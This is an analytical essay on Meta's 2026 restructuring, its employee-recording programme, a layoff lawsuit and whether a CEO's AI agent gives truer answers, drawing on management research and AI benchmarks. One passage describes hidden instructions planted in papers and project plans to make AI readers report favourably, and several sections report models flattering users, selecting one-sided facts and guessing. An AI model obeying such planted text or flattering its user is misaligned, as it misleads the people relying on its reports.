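The chief executives could have been giving these division heads more power or controlling them more closely. Rajan and Wulf leaned towards the first interpretation in 2006, but Wulf had changed her mind by 2012, when she published *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised*. Executives she interviewed talked about getting closer to their businesses, and data on how chief executives spent their time showed that those at flatter companies were more involved with the people below them. Wulf concluded that flattening can move control and decisions towards the top, although companies usually promise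 the opposite.

This casts some doubt on Zuckerberg's claim that flattening gives individuals more power, but the evidence is only suggestive. The companies chose to remove layers, and some chief executives may have done so because they already wanted more control. The surveys also covered only the top of each hierarchy, whereas Meta's playbook removed the managers just above the people who write the code. Wulf's findings are more relevant to the CEO agent, because it brings the chief executive closer to the divisions, as removing a layer near the top does.

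### What middle managers contribute

Some managers get more output from the same workers than others do, which would be unlikely if managers only relayed messages. Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton measured this difference in *The Value of Bosses* (2015), using records from a large service company that tracked each worker's output by computer. Workers changed supervisors often, so the economists could compare the same person's output under different supervisors. Replacing a supervisor from the bottom 10% with one from the top 10% raised a team's output by about as much as adding one worker to a team of nine. Most of the effect appeared to come from teaching, because workers kept some of the improvement after they changed supervisors.

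*Making the Invisible Hand Visible* (2023), Virginia Minni's study of office staff at a multinational company, suggests that good managers also notice what people are suited to. Employees who came under a high-performing manager were more likely to move to another kind of job within the company, and their careers went better for years afterwards. The knowledge needed to judge what suits someone seldom appears in project files, although an agent with access to years of that person's work might pick up part of it.

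Both studies measure the difference between good and bad managers, so they don't show that a company needs many managers. A company could do better by keeping only the managers who teach best. But each of them would then have more people to teach, and at 50 to one they could not give anyone much time. Lazear and colleagues also studied routine work whose output is easy to count, which is very different from designing a new product.

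Even start-ups, the companies Meta wants to resemble, seem to benefit from some hierarchy. Saerom Lee found that video-game start-ups with more layers of management sold more games, though their games were less original, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Lee advises founders to plan for managers early, because it is very hard to switch from a flat structure to a hierarchical one while a company is busy developing its ideas. Early employees who joined because the company was flat may also leave when managers arrive.

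Lee and his co-authors later ran a field experiment with about 8,000 job-seekers to test how they react to flat companies. The share of women among the applicants fell when the job advertisement mentioned a flat structure, although many people expect such a structure to appeal to women. Women were more likely to expect a heavy workload and few chances of promotion. The experiment suggests that flattening Meta will put off some of the talented people Zuckerberg hopes it will help attract.

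### What a defender of the agent can reply

The best reply is that layers of management are a poor source of the friction Ottino and Uzzi value. A manager whose project is failing has an incentive to report it late. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinates who withhold information from the boss are those who disagree with her and have a large stake in a project. They are also the people a chief executive most needs to hear from. An agent that finds the engineer's message does not need the managers in between to pass it on. This argument is persuasive for facts about the state of a project but less so for judgements, since a file may show that a product failed without recording what the people involved would do differently.

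A chief executive can also tell the agent to disagree with him. Ottino and Uzzi themselves recommend using AI as a "sparring partner" that looks for evidence against the user's position and keeps competing interpretations under consideration. There is some evidence that AI can supply a perspective its user lacks. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist. People who worked alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, and their ideas drew on both kinds of expertise. However, nobody in the experiment had to tell a powerful person that he was wrong.

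Requested disagreement may also be less useful than sincere disagreement. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had groups discuss a problem either with someone who held a minority view or with someone assigned to argue for it. The groups with the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. An agent told to argue the other side resembles the assigned dissenter, and its user can stop it with another instruction. Zuckerberg could also dismiss a manager who annoyed him, and nobody at the company could overrule him because he holds a majority of Meta's votes. But a manager who objects anyway is risking her job, so he can judge from that how serious she is.

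Zuckerberg can use the agent and still talk to people. If it saves him an hour of status meetings, he could spend that hour with an engineer who thinks his strategy is mistaken. It is harder to guess whether he would. He used to have to talk to people to get an answer, and one of them might bring up the faulty batteries. Now he has to seek those conversations out. Wulf's use of executives' time records suggests comparing his calendars from before and after he got the agent to see how many hours he spends with people who know something he does not.

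## The employees' case against the programme

Employees objected more to what the wider programme required of them than to Zuckerberg's own agent. As they saw it, Meta graded them on using AI, recorded them to train it, moved thousands of them into jobs producing more data for it, and then laid people off. No single document contains all of these complaints. Some employees signed a petition against the recording, others resented their new jobs, and 26 people sued after Meta selected them for dismissal.

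The timing made these grievances hard to separate. Reuters revealed the recording programme on 21 April 2026, and Meta confirmed later the same week that it would cut 10% of its staff. It announced the transfers on 18 May, two days before the layoffs.

### Recording employees' work

Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative, or MCI. Software on US employees' work computers captured their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and took occasional screenshots. It ran only on approved applications and websites, but RTÉ reports that hundreds were approved, including LinkedIn, Wikipedia and Slack. Gmail was approved too. When employees asked about their private messages, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth suggested they avoid personal email on their work computers, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

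The stated purpose was to teach agents to use ordinary software. Meta told staff that AI models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Recordings can help a model learn to predict a person's next action because they pair what was on the screen with what the person did next. Such records are scarce. In 2024 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and now leads Meta's superintelligence team, said that nobody had a pool of valuable agent data "just sitting around anywhere". Meta had tens of thousands of people using computers all day. It told them in an internal memo that they could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work", as Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) reports.

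Many employees feared that they were training their own replacements. The recordings alone could not have replaced an engineer, because nobody's job consists only of using dropdown menus. But an agent that gets stuck at a menu needs a person to finish the task, and fixing that would let Meta automate much more office work. In a memo quoted by Platformer, Bosworth expected agents to do most of the work, with employees directing them and checking the results. Executives were also considering much smaller teams, though most employees did not know the details.

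Platformer compares MCI to Taylorism, the practice of timing factory workers' movements so that managers could standardise skilled work and give it to lower-paid workers. The comparison fits the programme's long-term aim better than its immediate effect. Managers with a stopwatch could demand a faster pace the same day, whereas Meta promised not to use MCI data in performance reviews.

US employees could not opt out of the programme. When one asked, Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Meta did not run the programme in Europe, which Platformer attributes to privacy law and worker protections there. Bosworth said that MCI had passed a privacy review, and Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content. Employees still worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit-card details.

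In early June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo described in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). A pause would help someone filling in a visa form, if she remembered to start it, but not a colleague whose private message appeared on another person's screen. The petitioners rejected the offer and demanded that Meta scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever".

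On 22 June Meta paused the programme (Washenko, 2026) for a different reason. One of its engineers had discovered that people across the company could see data collected through MCI, including private conversations. The discovery discredited Meta's main defence, that employees could trust it to look after the recordings.

The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not cancelled it but indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The company has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any models on them. There appear to be no reports that the programme had restarted by early December.

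### Engineers moved to data work

Meta also needed people to prepare training data deliberately. On 18 May, chief people officer Janelle Gale told staff that 7,000 of them would move into several new groups working on AI products, including agents and apps. She wrote that the flatter structure and smaller teams would "make the work more rewarding", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026).

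Some of the employees who moved disagreed. Kanchwala's *'Most People Find The Work Soul-Crushing'*, which covers the unrest in Applied AI, takes its title from one description of the new work. Someone interrupted a livestreamed staff meeting there with an expletive-filled outburst. Zuckerberg acknowledged the distress in a memo but defended the changes as a way to strengthen Meta's AI work.

It is unclear how many people Meta moved to data work. Gale's 7,000 were about 9% of the workforce, but she described their new groups as building products as well as preparing data. Gergely Orosz estimated that product and infrastructure teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to data work. If all 7,000 were engineers from those teams, the teams would have had between 23,000 and 35,000 engineers before the move (7,000 ÷ 0.3 and 7,000 ÷ 0.2). That is possible at a company of Meta's size, but it assumes that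 none of the 7,000 were designers, managers or people who moved to build apps. Either the teams were smaller than that or Orosz's estimate is somewhat high. His estimate may also reflect the teams he heard from, which were probably among the worst affected.

Meta had a reason to use its own engineers for this work. Experienced engineers can write realistic coding tasks and spot subtle mistakes in a model's answers that cheaper contractors might miss. But their old teams lose that expertise, and engineers who joined Meta to build products may not stay long in a job marking a model's work.

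### Morale, the petition and resignations

Meta's internal Pulse survey is the best single measure of discontent. Favourable sentiment fell from 74% to 55%, still a majority, according to Politis's summary of the Reuters investigation. The summary doesn't give the survey's dates or the wording of its questions, so it is unclear how much the layoffs, the transfers and the tracking each contributed to the drop. But if the respondents were typical of the workforce, the 19-point fall represents around 14,000 people, about twice as many as Meta moved into AI roles, so discontent had spread well beyond the engineers in Applied AI.

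Employees also protested openly. They filled the internal network with complaints about the tracking, and some confronted Bosworth directly. Several called the programme "dystopian".

The petition against MCI is the best-documented example of labour organising at Meta in this period. It had more than 1,500 signatures in early June and eventually more than 1,800, between 2% and 3% of the workforce. The number of people who agreed with it was probably much higher, because European staff, whom MCI did not record, had less reason to sign, and signing meant openly opposing a programme led by the chief technology officer soon after a large round of layoffs.

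The petition may have helped win the 30-minute pauses and the exemptions, but only a data leak stopped the recording. Europe's legal protections achieved more because they kept the programme out from the start.

Resignations are harder to assess. Orosz describes a "resignation wave" that began with the layoffs and transfers, but gives no numbers. Meta's headcount does not show a large wave. Apart from the people laid off in May, the workforce shrank by only about 1% between June and September. New recruits could have hidden some departures, however, and even a few resignations can do a lot of damage if the best engineers leave. Orosz argues that they are usually the ones who do, because they have the most offers from other companies and can leave when they stop feeling secure, while people with fewer options stay.

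Meta's attempts to improve morale included better snacks and more hackathons, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Had a Secret Plan to Replace Meta Staff With AI* (Tangermann, 2026). These measures could hardly reassure employees worried about losing their jobs.

### The lawsuit over the layoff list

Twenty-six employees, using pseudonyms, sued Meta in a federal court in California on 14 July. They alleged that the company had chosen people for dismissal with "a constellation of internal artificial-intelligence systems" rather than relying on the judgement of managers who knew their work, according to the complaint quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). The systems they named include Metamate, an assistant built on a language model, and "second-brain" agents trained by employees. Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit* adds that the plaintiffs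 described a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history. They also said that Meta's tools measured how much AI each employee used.

About half of the plaintiffs had taken leave for pregnancy or to care for family. Fortune (2026) counts eight women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, four men who had taken parental leave, and one woman who had cared for a relative. Others had disabilities or had taken medical leave. The plaintiffs say AI tools scored their productivity while they were away and that Meta then used the scores against them (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*).

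A system could disadvantage these people without any information about their health or families. Suppose two engineers each complete ten pieces of work a month, but over six months one works throughout and the other is on leave for four. The first completes 60 pieces and the second 20. Ranking them by total output puts the second far below the first, while ranking them by output per month worked puts them level. Measures of AI use have the same problem, because someone on leave uses none. In US law, a rule that looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others has a "disparate impact".

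Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. It also denied considering employees' AI usage when choosing whom to dismiss or reviewing performance. The denial about reviews is hard to reconcile with Meta's guidance, which tied reviews to "AI-driven impact". Perhaps Meta means that reviewers judged what employees achieved with AI and ignored how often they used it. That distinction would have mattered little to an employee deciding whether to use an agent.

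Even if people made every decision, a manager who ranked the two engineers in the example by total output would treat the second one just as unfairly as software would. Judging the claim would require knowing which figures the decision-makers saw and whether they allowed for leave.

The plaintiffs have not yet shown that Meta used the systems they named to select people for layoffs. If the keystroke data came from MCI, Meta had observed most employees for only about a month before the layoffs, which is a short time on which to base a score. The "second-brain" agents may or may not include the Second Brain tool that the Journal described. If Meta did use such a tool to select people, employees would have strong reasons to keep their notes out of it, which would make it less useful for answering questions about projects.

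Twenty-six cases also cannot establish a pattern. If 5% of Meta's staff had recently taken protected leave, a random selection of 8,000 employees would include about 400 of them. Showing discrimination would require comparing the layoff rate among people who had taken leave with the rate among everyone else, and the plaintiffs do not have the Meta records needed for that comparison.

Judge William Orrick gave this problem a lot of weight when he refused in mid-July to block the dismissals. He wrote that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened" and that, without evidence to the contrary, he had to accept Meta's account. He also found that losing a job was not the "irreparable harm" required for an emergency order (Carrier Management, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers took some comfort from his acknowledgement that the case raised "serious questions". Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta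 Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* notes that he left open a longer-lasting order for plaintiffs on Meta-sponsored visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get such an order (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). The evidence had not persuaded him that they would probably win, and he thought their claims belonged in arbitration, the private process they had agreed to use for disputes with Meta. They had already begun individual arbitrations by then. No final ruling on the order appears to be public.

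In arbitration the plaintiffs can ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions, which is probably the best chance of finding out what happened. But arbitration is confidential, so if an audit found that a score had penalised people for taking leave, other employees scored the same way might never hear about it.

### What a team loses when it shrinks

Employees who kept their jobs had other reasons to object. Gergely Orosz argues that very small teams have problems with absences and on-call duty, and that they also lose things a count of features doesn't measure. The on-call problem is worse than the size of a pod suggests, because pods include designers and product managers. A pod of four with two engineers would have to put each engineer on call every other week or share the duty with another pod.

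The most immediate loss is knowledge, as teams found when their only experts moved to data labelling. The risk depends on how many people share a piece of knowledge. If each member of a team has a 30% chance of leaving, the team has a 30% chance of losing something that only one person knows, but only about a 3% chance of losing something that three people know (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). A team of 15 can easily have three people learn the same system, but a pod of four would need almost everyone to learn it.

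Meta can recover some of the lost knowledge in two ways. Engineers who moved within the company can still answer questions, unlike those Meta laid off. Agents can also document how software works, as they did when they found more than 50 unwritten rules in Meta's data pipelines. But they are less likely to find out why a team rejected a design three years ago if nobody wrote down the reason.

The damage to training would take longer to appear. On a large team, Orosz writes, engineers work with more colleagues, get more feedback and hear more discussion of difficult decisions. Someone who spends most of the day with an AI gets less of this, and Orosz doubts that the AI's judgement is a good substitute. He accepts that a tiny team can do very well if everyone in it is experienced, knows the field well and no longer cares about professional growth. Meta could probably fill many pods with such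 people now, but if pods do not train junior engineers, it will eventually have to hire experienced staff from companies that do.

Orosz also worries that pods may leave engineers too little spare time. Engineers on a larger team can occasionally leave urgent work to others and try an idea, and he thinks innovation often comes from this. Agents could free up time in a pod by doing its routine work, but only if managers do not immediately fill that time with more projects.

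He argues from experience and conversations, not measurements. The teams he describes as struggling had also suddenly lost 30–40% of their members, so their troubles are weak evidence about teams that were small from the start. He himself mentions a human-resources software start-up with 70 engineers where one engineer runs each project, and the company says this works well. Its engineers chose a company that works this way, whereas Meta imposed the change on many of its engineers.

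### Why higher output can cost jobs

Erik Meijer, a computer scientist who used to work at Facebook, gives employees a reason to worry even if the agents work as Meta hopes. He argues that a product can absorb only so many new features, so once engineers can build more than that, the company needs fewer engineers.

For example, if a product can absorb 100 new features a year and each engineer builds five, the company needs 20 engineers. If agents double each engineer's output, it needs ten. The other ten could keep their jobs only if the company found something else worth building.

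This directly challenges Susan Li, the chief financial officer, who said that Meta leaned towards using AI to build more products. Meijer's limit applies most clearly to a single app, where another button may annoy more users than it helps. A company can avoid it by launching new apps, as Meta did with three in one summer, or by giving engineers work that users never notice, such as making software more reliable or cheaper to run. But people have limited time for apps, so new products may take some of their users from old ones. Meijer's argument is therefore strong for teams that maintain a mature product and weaker for the company as a whole.

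The programme also puts employees in a difficult position. An engineer who learns to use agents well improves her performance review and is less likely to lose her job. But if all her colleagues do the same, the team may produce more than the product needs, and some of them will lose their jobs anyway. If one engineer refuses to use agents, she can't prevent this and only makes herself easier to dismiss.

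### Redeployments and home-made tools

Meta's main answer, according to Outlook Business, is that it found thousands of people other work in priority teams. The 7,000 people who moved in May kept their salaries, and without those transfers the layoffs might have been almost twice as large. But the transfers are also one of the employees' main complaints. Although Meta can fairly say that data labelling is better than unemployment, an engineer can reasonably object that nobody let her choose between them.

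After the layoffs, Meta launched an advertisement themed "betting on people". According to Politis, Reuters saw it as part of a public-relations campaign that also included Zuckerberg's August essay. An advertisement is poor evidence of how a company treats its staff. Meta gave better evidence when it let some engineers return to their old teams, because it wanted their labour elsewhere.

The tools that employees built themselves are stronger evidence that workers don't simply oppose AI. An employee created Second Brain, and Jagjit Chawla and his colleagues made their own assistants before Meta offered assistants to everyone.

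An employee can consistently welcome these tools and sign the petition. Someone who builds an assistant to sort her inbox decides what it can read, gets the benefit herself and can switch it off. MCI took data from her for Meta's benefit, and at first she could not refuse. Meta partly accepted this distinction when it indicated that any future version would be optional. If the programme returns, the share of employees who join will be a better guide to their views than the petition was, provided that Meta does not reward joining in performance reviews.

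## Whether an agent gives a chief executive a truer picture

Zuckerberg could ask his staff anything he asks his agent, so the fair test of the agent is whether it answers better than they would. A better answer might be more accurate, more complete, quicker, or more open about problems he would rather not hear about. These qualities can conflict. For example, a project manager who takes two days and plays down a delay may still be more accurate than an agent that replies in twenty seconds from an old plan.

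Nobody has published a test of whether Zuckerberg's agent gives him a truer picture of the company, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from tests of agents on simulated company records, experiments on how models treat their users, and studies of how employees report to their bosses. Speed is the easiest question to settle, because even a slow agent takes only minutes to search, while a question passed through several managers can easily take a day.

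### Answering from mixed company records

*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HERB, an early test of this kind from Salesforce. The researchers used language models to simulate a software company and scattered the answers to common workplace questions across its chats, documents and meeting transcripts. The best system averaged about 33 points out of 100.

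Scores on newer tests are much higher. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 500 questions about some 512,000 invented documents. GPT-5.4 answered 68.8% correctly when a keyword search gave it ten documents per question. When the model explored the files itself, it answered 60.6% correctly, but its answers contained more of the required facts (61.1% against 56.0%). The questions differ from HERB's, so the higher scores do not measure progress directly. Onyx, which helped develop the test, sells software for searching company records.

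The most recent results come from *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), which simulated 30 projects with 7,140 records, including chat messages, emails, slides and charts. As in a real company, old versions stayed in the files after someone corrected them. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of ten models, on several kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Accuracy with 10 records | Accuracy with 50 records |
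|---|---|---|
| A fact stated in a record | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| A calculation from recorded values | 58.1% | 71.6% |
| Sources that conflict | 36.3% | 55.2% |
| What a record showed at an earlier time | 32.5% | 56.1% |
| No answer in the records | 65.5% | 72.4% |
| All 1,613 questions | 52.6% | 68.0% |

Overall accuracy reached 77.2% with 100 records and a larger search model. Weak models gained nothing from the extra records, so adding records helps only if the model can interpret them.

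Conflicting records caused many of the errors. In one project, a team corrected an interview count from 43 to 34 and added a new row with a count of 23. When asked for the number in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34. In the test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with keyword search correctly answered 18 of 20 questions about conflicting information. But that test accepted only the latest value as correct, whereas Lee and colleagues also asked about earlier ones. A chief executive usually wants the latest date for a launch, but he also needs the earlier dates if he wants to know how many times it has slipped.

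Today's agents would probably score above 77%, because Lee and colleagues searched only once per question and stronger models have since come out. In the test by Gruenbaum and colleagues, results depended heavily on the model. On eight questions whose answers depended on facts that no document stated, Claude Fable 5.1 was right in 18 of 24 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol was right in at most 2. When every rule needed for the answer was written down and the agents could run code, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions.

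One of the eight questions concerned a discount that a salesperson had promised a customer on a recorded call, worth five points for each month in which the customer reported an urgent fault, up to fifteen. The contract record showed a discount of zero. To answer correctly, an agent had to find the promise among 23 calls and then count the months in the support system. In one of its two set-ups, Claude Fable 5.1 was right in all twelve attempts at questions of this kind. This is encouraging for the use of agents to find unwelcome news, because the agent found a commitment that the official record left out. Real conversations would be harder, because the promise here was a single clear sentence at the end of a transcript, and people with something to hide are usually less explicit.

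Simulated records are also tidier than real ones. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) studied companies in six industries and found data split between many databases, with duplicates and inconsistencies. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built its tasks from real workplace sessions. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, scored 0.663 out of 1 on 120 of these tasks. They included producing finished files, so the score reflects more than finding answers.

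None of these results shows whether the agent is more accurate than the staff, because the tests didn't include people. Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test. A vice-president answering from memory might well get fewer than 77% of such questions right. But she would probably know which roadmap her own team uses, a question that no agent in the Gruenbaum test answered correctly.

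### Briefings that leave things out

Chief executives ask both narrow and broad questions. *WinSyn* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on daily briefings and project status reports, which are close to what Zuckerberg might want each morning. The agents used GPT-5.4 to search the emails of four simulated projects, each with 22 to 25 employees.

On these long answers, the agents scored 0.76 and 0.82 out of 1 for soundness, meaning they seldom contradicted the reference answer. They scored only 0.50 and 0.43 for completeness, so they left out about half the key information. No project had more than 181 emails, which GPT-5.4 could have read in full. Meta's records are much larger, though newer models may be more thorough.

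Omissions are more dangerous to a chief executive than false statements. He can check a claim about Heron by following its link, but if the briefing leaves Heron out, he has no link to follow. Staff also leave things out, and no test has compared their omissions with the agent's.

In GDP.pdf, a test created by Surge AI that involves no searching, models answer professional questions from long documents, and experts list what a good answer must contain. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported in September that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every requirement on 33.2% of tasks. A model can score this low even if most of its answers are nearly complete. If a task had twelve requirements and a model met each of them 91% of the time, it would meet all twelve only about a third of the time. An answer that misses one of twelve requirements is still useful, unless it leaves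 out what the chief executive needed to know.

### Guessing when the answer is missing

An agent that admits it cannot find something is much safer than one that makes up an answer. Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on a broad set of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those where the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

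The rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These percentages cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of the total. When it gave an answer, it was therefore right about 93% of the time. A model that also got 58% correct but guessed at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would be wrong on about 25% of all questions, and only 70% of its answers would be right. Gemini 4 Argon guessed less than Carbon but also got fewer questions right, at 48%, so a chief executive might reasonably prefer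 either model.

But the test measures what models remember, and an agent that searches company files mostly does not rely on memory. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had a guessing rate of 92% on an earlier version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But when Lee and colleagues gave it records that did not contain the answer, it recognised this about 65–72% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was right on all 20 of their questions about missing information.

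Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between those two results. Lee and colleagues wrote some of their questions by changing one detail of a question that was answerable from the records, so the records contained something close to what the model needed. A chief executive will often ask questions like that. If he asks for the cost of delaying Heron to July and the records contain only the cost of a delay to August, an agent may give him the August figure.

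### Agreement with the user

A model can also go wrong because of what its user seems to want. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues disputed the answers that three chatbots had given to mathematical and medical questions. The chatbots changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases, but changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. All three chatbots are now old, and newer models may be less likely to abandon a correct answer.

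Zuckerberg could put the same pressure on his agent by replying, "Are you sure? The team told me June." The agent could cite the engineer's message, so it should be harder to sway than a chatbot relying on memory. None of the company-record tests described above checked this.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people who got agreeable answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the agreeable model more. Personal conflicts are very different from product schedules, but the finding about trust is relevant to an executive who chooses his own tools, since he may pick the agent that agrees with him and believe it is better.

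In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues studied a case closer to retrieval. They had 3,285 people discuss politics with chatbots that either supported or challenged their views. The supportive chatbots made people more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting facts from one side. Flattery made the conversations more enjoyable but did little to change opinions. People considered the supportive chatbots unbiased. An agent could mislead a chief executive in the same way by choosing the passages that fit his question, even if every statement were true and every source link worked.

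He can reduce the risk by hiding his own opinion. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), Kim and Khashabi found that models were more likely to accept an objection when a user raised it in reply than when the models judged both positions side by side. So "Compare the evidence for June and for August" is a better request than "I think June is still fine, isn't it?"

### The executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

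*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, Harvard Business Review, 2025) describes the best-known experiment with executives. The researchers showed about 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict it a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT, the other half discussed the question with their peers, and everyone could revise their forecast.

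The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and confident, and its forecasts got worse. The group that talked to peers became more cautious, and its forecasts improved.

The finding about accuracy depends on a single price, because everyone predicted Nvidia's shares over the same month. If the shares had risen sharply, the more optimistic group would have been more accurate. The shifts in optimism and confidence are more convincing because they do not depend on that price and the study had about 300 participants.

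Little of this applies to looking up facts in internal records, because the experiment involved predicting next month's share price, which nobody could look up. It applies better to questions such as "How many headsets will we sell next year?", where an agent can collect past sales but has to guess at the future. The peers in the experiment also had no reason to please each other. Zuckerberg's vice-presidents depend on him for their jobs, so they may be worse advisers.

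### How far staff reports can be trusted

People dislike passing on bad news even when nothing is at stake for them. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the "MUM effect" in 1970, after experiments in which people relayed good news to a stranger more readily than bad news.

Employees have more to lose. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. A common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker. The sample was small, and the figure does not show how often any one person kept quiet.

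Snow, Keil and Wallace surveyed software project managers for *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007) and found that the managers biased about 60% of their status reports. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so at least 40% of all reports made a project look better than its manager thought it was. These figures rely on the managers' own accounts, and some of the biases may have been small. Even so, a fair comparison would be between an agent and staff who sometimes bias their reports.

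An agent that relies on a rosy status report will give a rosy answer. Its advantage is that it can also read the underlying fault reports, test results and messages between engineers, which people produced to get work done rather than to impress a chief executive.

A boss who knows that one director always promises delivery a month too early can add a month to that director's dates. This is harder to do if an agent blends the director's report with other sources and does not show who wrote what.

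### Records written by other agents

The material a CEO agent draws on will be less useful if agents write more of it. Meta's agents already write briefings for employees and documentation for data pipelines. Nobody has published what share of Meta's internal text comes from agents or measured how that text affects later answers, so the effects have to be inferred from research done elsewhere.

Summaries tend to leave out qualifications in the original text. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made the findings sound more general than they were, even when instructed to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

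*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai et al., 2024) reports that search systems that match text by meaning often ranked a machine-written passage above a human one with the same content. If this also happens with company records, an engineer's original note could rank below a machine-written summary of it, even if the summary is worse.

An agent can also mistake copies of a claim for independent confirmation. Suppose one agent summarises the Heron plan for a weekly update, a second copies the plan's June date into a quarterly review, and a third puts it in someone's meeting notes. The chief executive's agent then finds four records that give June as the date, though only one person estimated it. It might even find an answer it gave him last month. Managers repeat each other too, but agents can repeat a claim in thousands of documents overnight.

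A company could label machine-written text and link each summary to the human record behind it, so that the agent could count the four Heron records as one. This would not help with a plan that an engineer and an agent drafted together, and most documents may soon be written that way.

### Writing for an agent that reads everything

Employees may write differently once they know the chief executive's agent reads their files. No one appears to have studied this inside a company, but people have changed what they write or say for similar audiences.

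Investors have used software to read company reports for years. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies whose reports attracted many automated downloads made those reports easier for machines to process. They also avoided words classed as negative by a dictionary widely used in such software, particularly after its publication in 2011. An employee whose chief executive can search her notes has a similar incentive, although the companies were writing for outsiders who could buy or sell their shares.

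Some writers go further and try to instruct the software. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. An employee could hide a similar instruction in a project plan so that any agent reading it would describe the project as on schedule. Developers can train agents to ignore such instructions, but no filter would catch an ordinary sentence that makes a project look good, because it isn't an instruction.

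A permanent record can also discourage open disagreement. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their past meetings existed, and the Fed soon began to publish them after a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) concluded that members afterwards became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. But *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found signs that less experienced members came better prepared afterwards, for example by citing more figures.

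By analogy, Zuckerberg's agent might lead employees to write more careful and more numerical plans but raise their doubts by phone. The answers he gets from the agent would then look better supported but be less candid. The effect would probably be stronger at Meta than at most companies in 2026, given the layoffs and the lawsuit over how Meta chose people for them. It could also take months to appear, so an agent that works well in its first weeks may work less well later, and the decline would be hard to notice from the answers alone.

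### A trial that would settle the matter

Meta could start by testing the agent on several hundred questions that Zuckerberg asked his staff over the past two years. The agent would answer each question from the records as they stood when he asked it, and outside reviewers would compare its answers and the staff's with what turned out to be true. The test would be inexpensive, and since most of the records date from before employees knew about the agent, it would show how well the agent works when nobody is writing for it.

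A trial on new questions, as they arise, would have to follow. The agent and the responsible staff would answer each question separately, and an editor would put both answers into the same format so that the reviewers could not tell which came from the agent. The reviewers would need permission to interview the people who did the work, because a check against documents alone would favour the agent.

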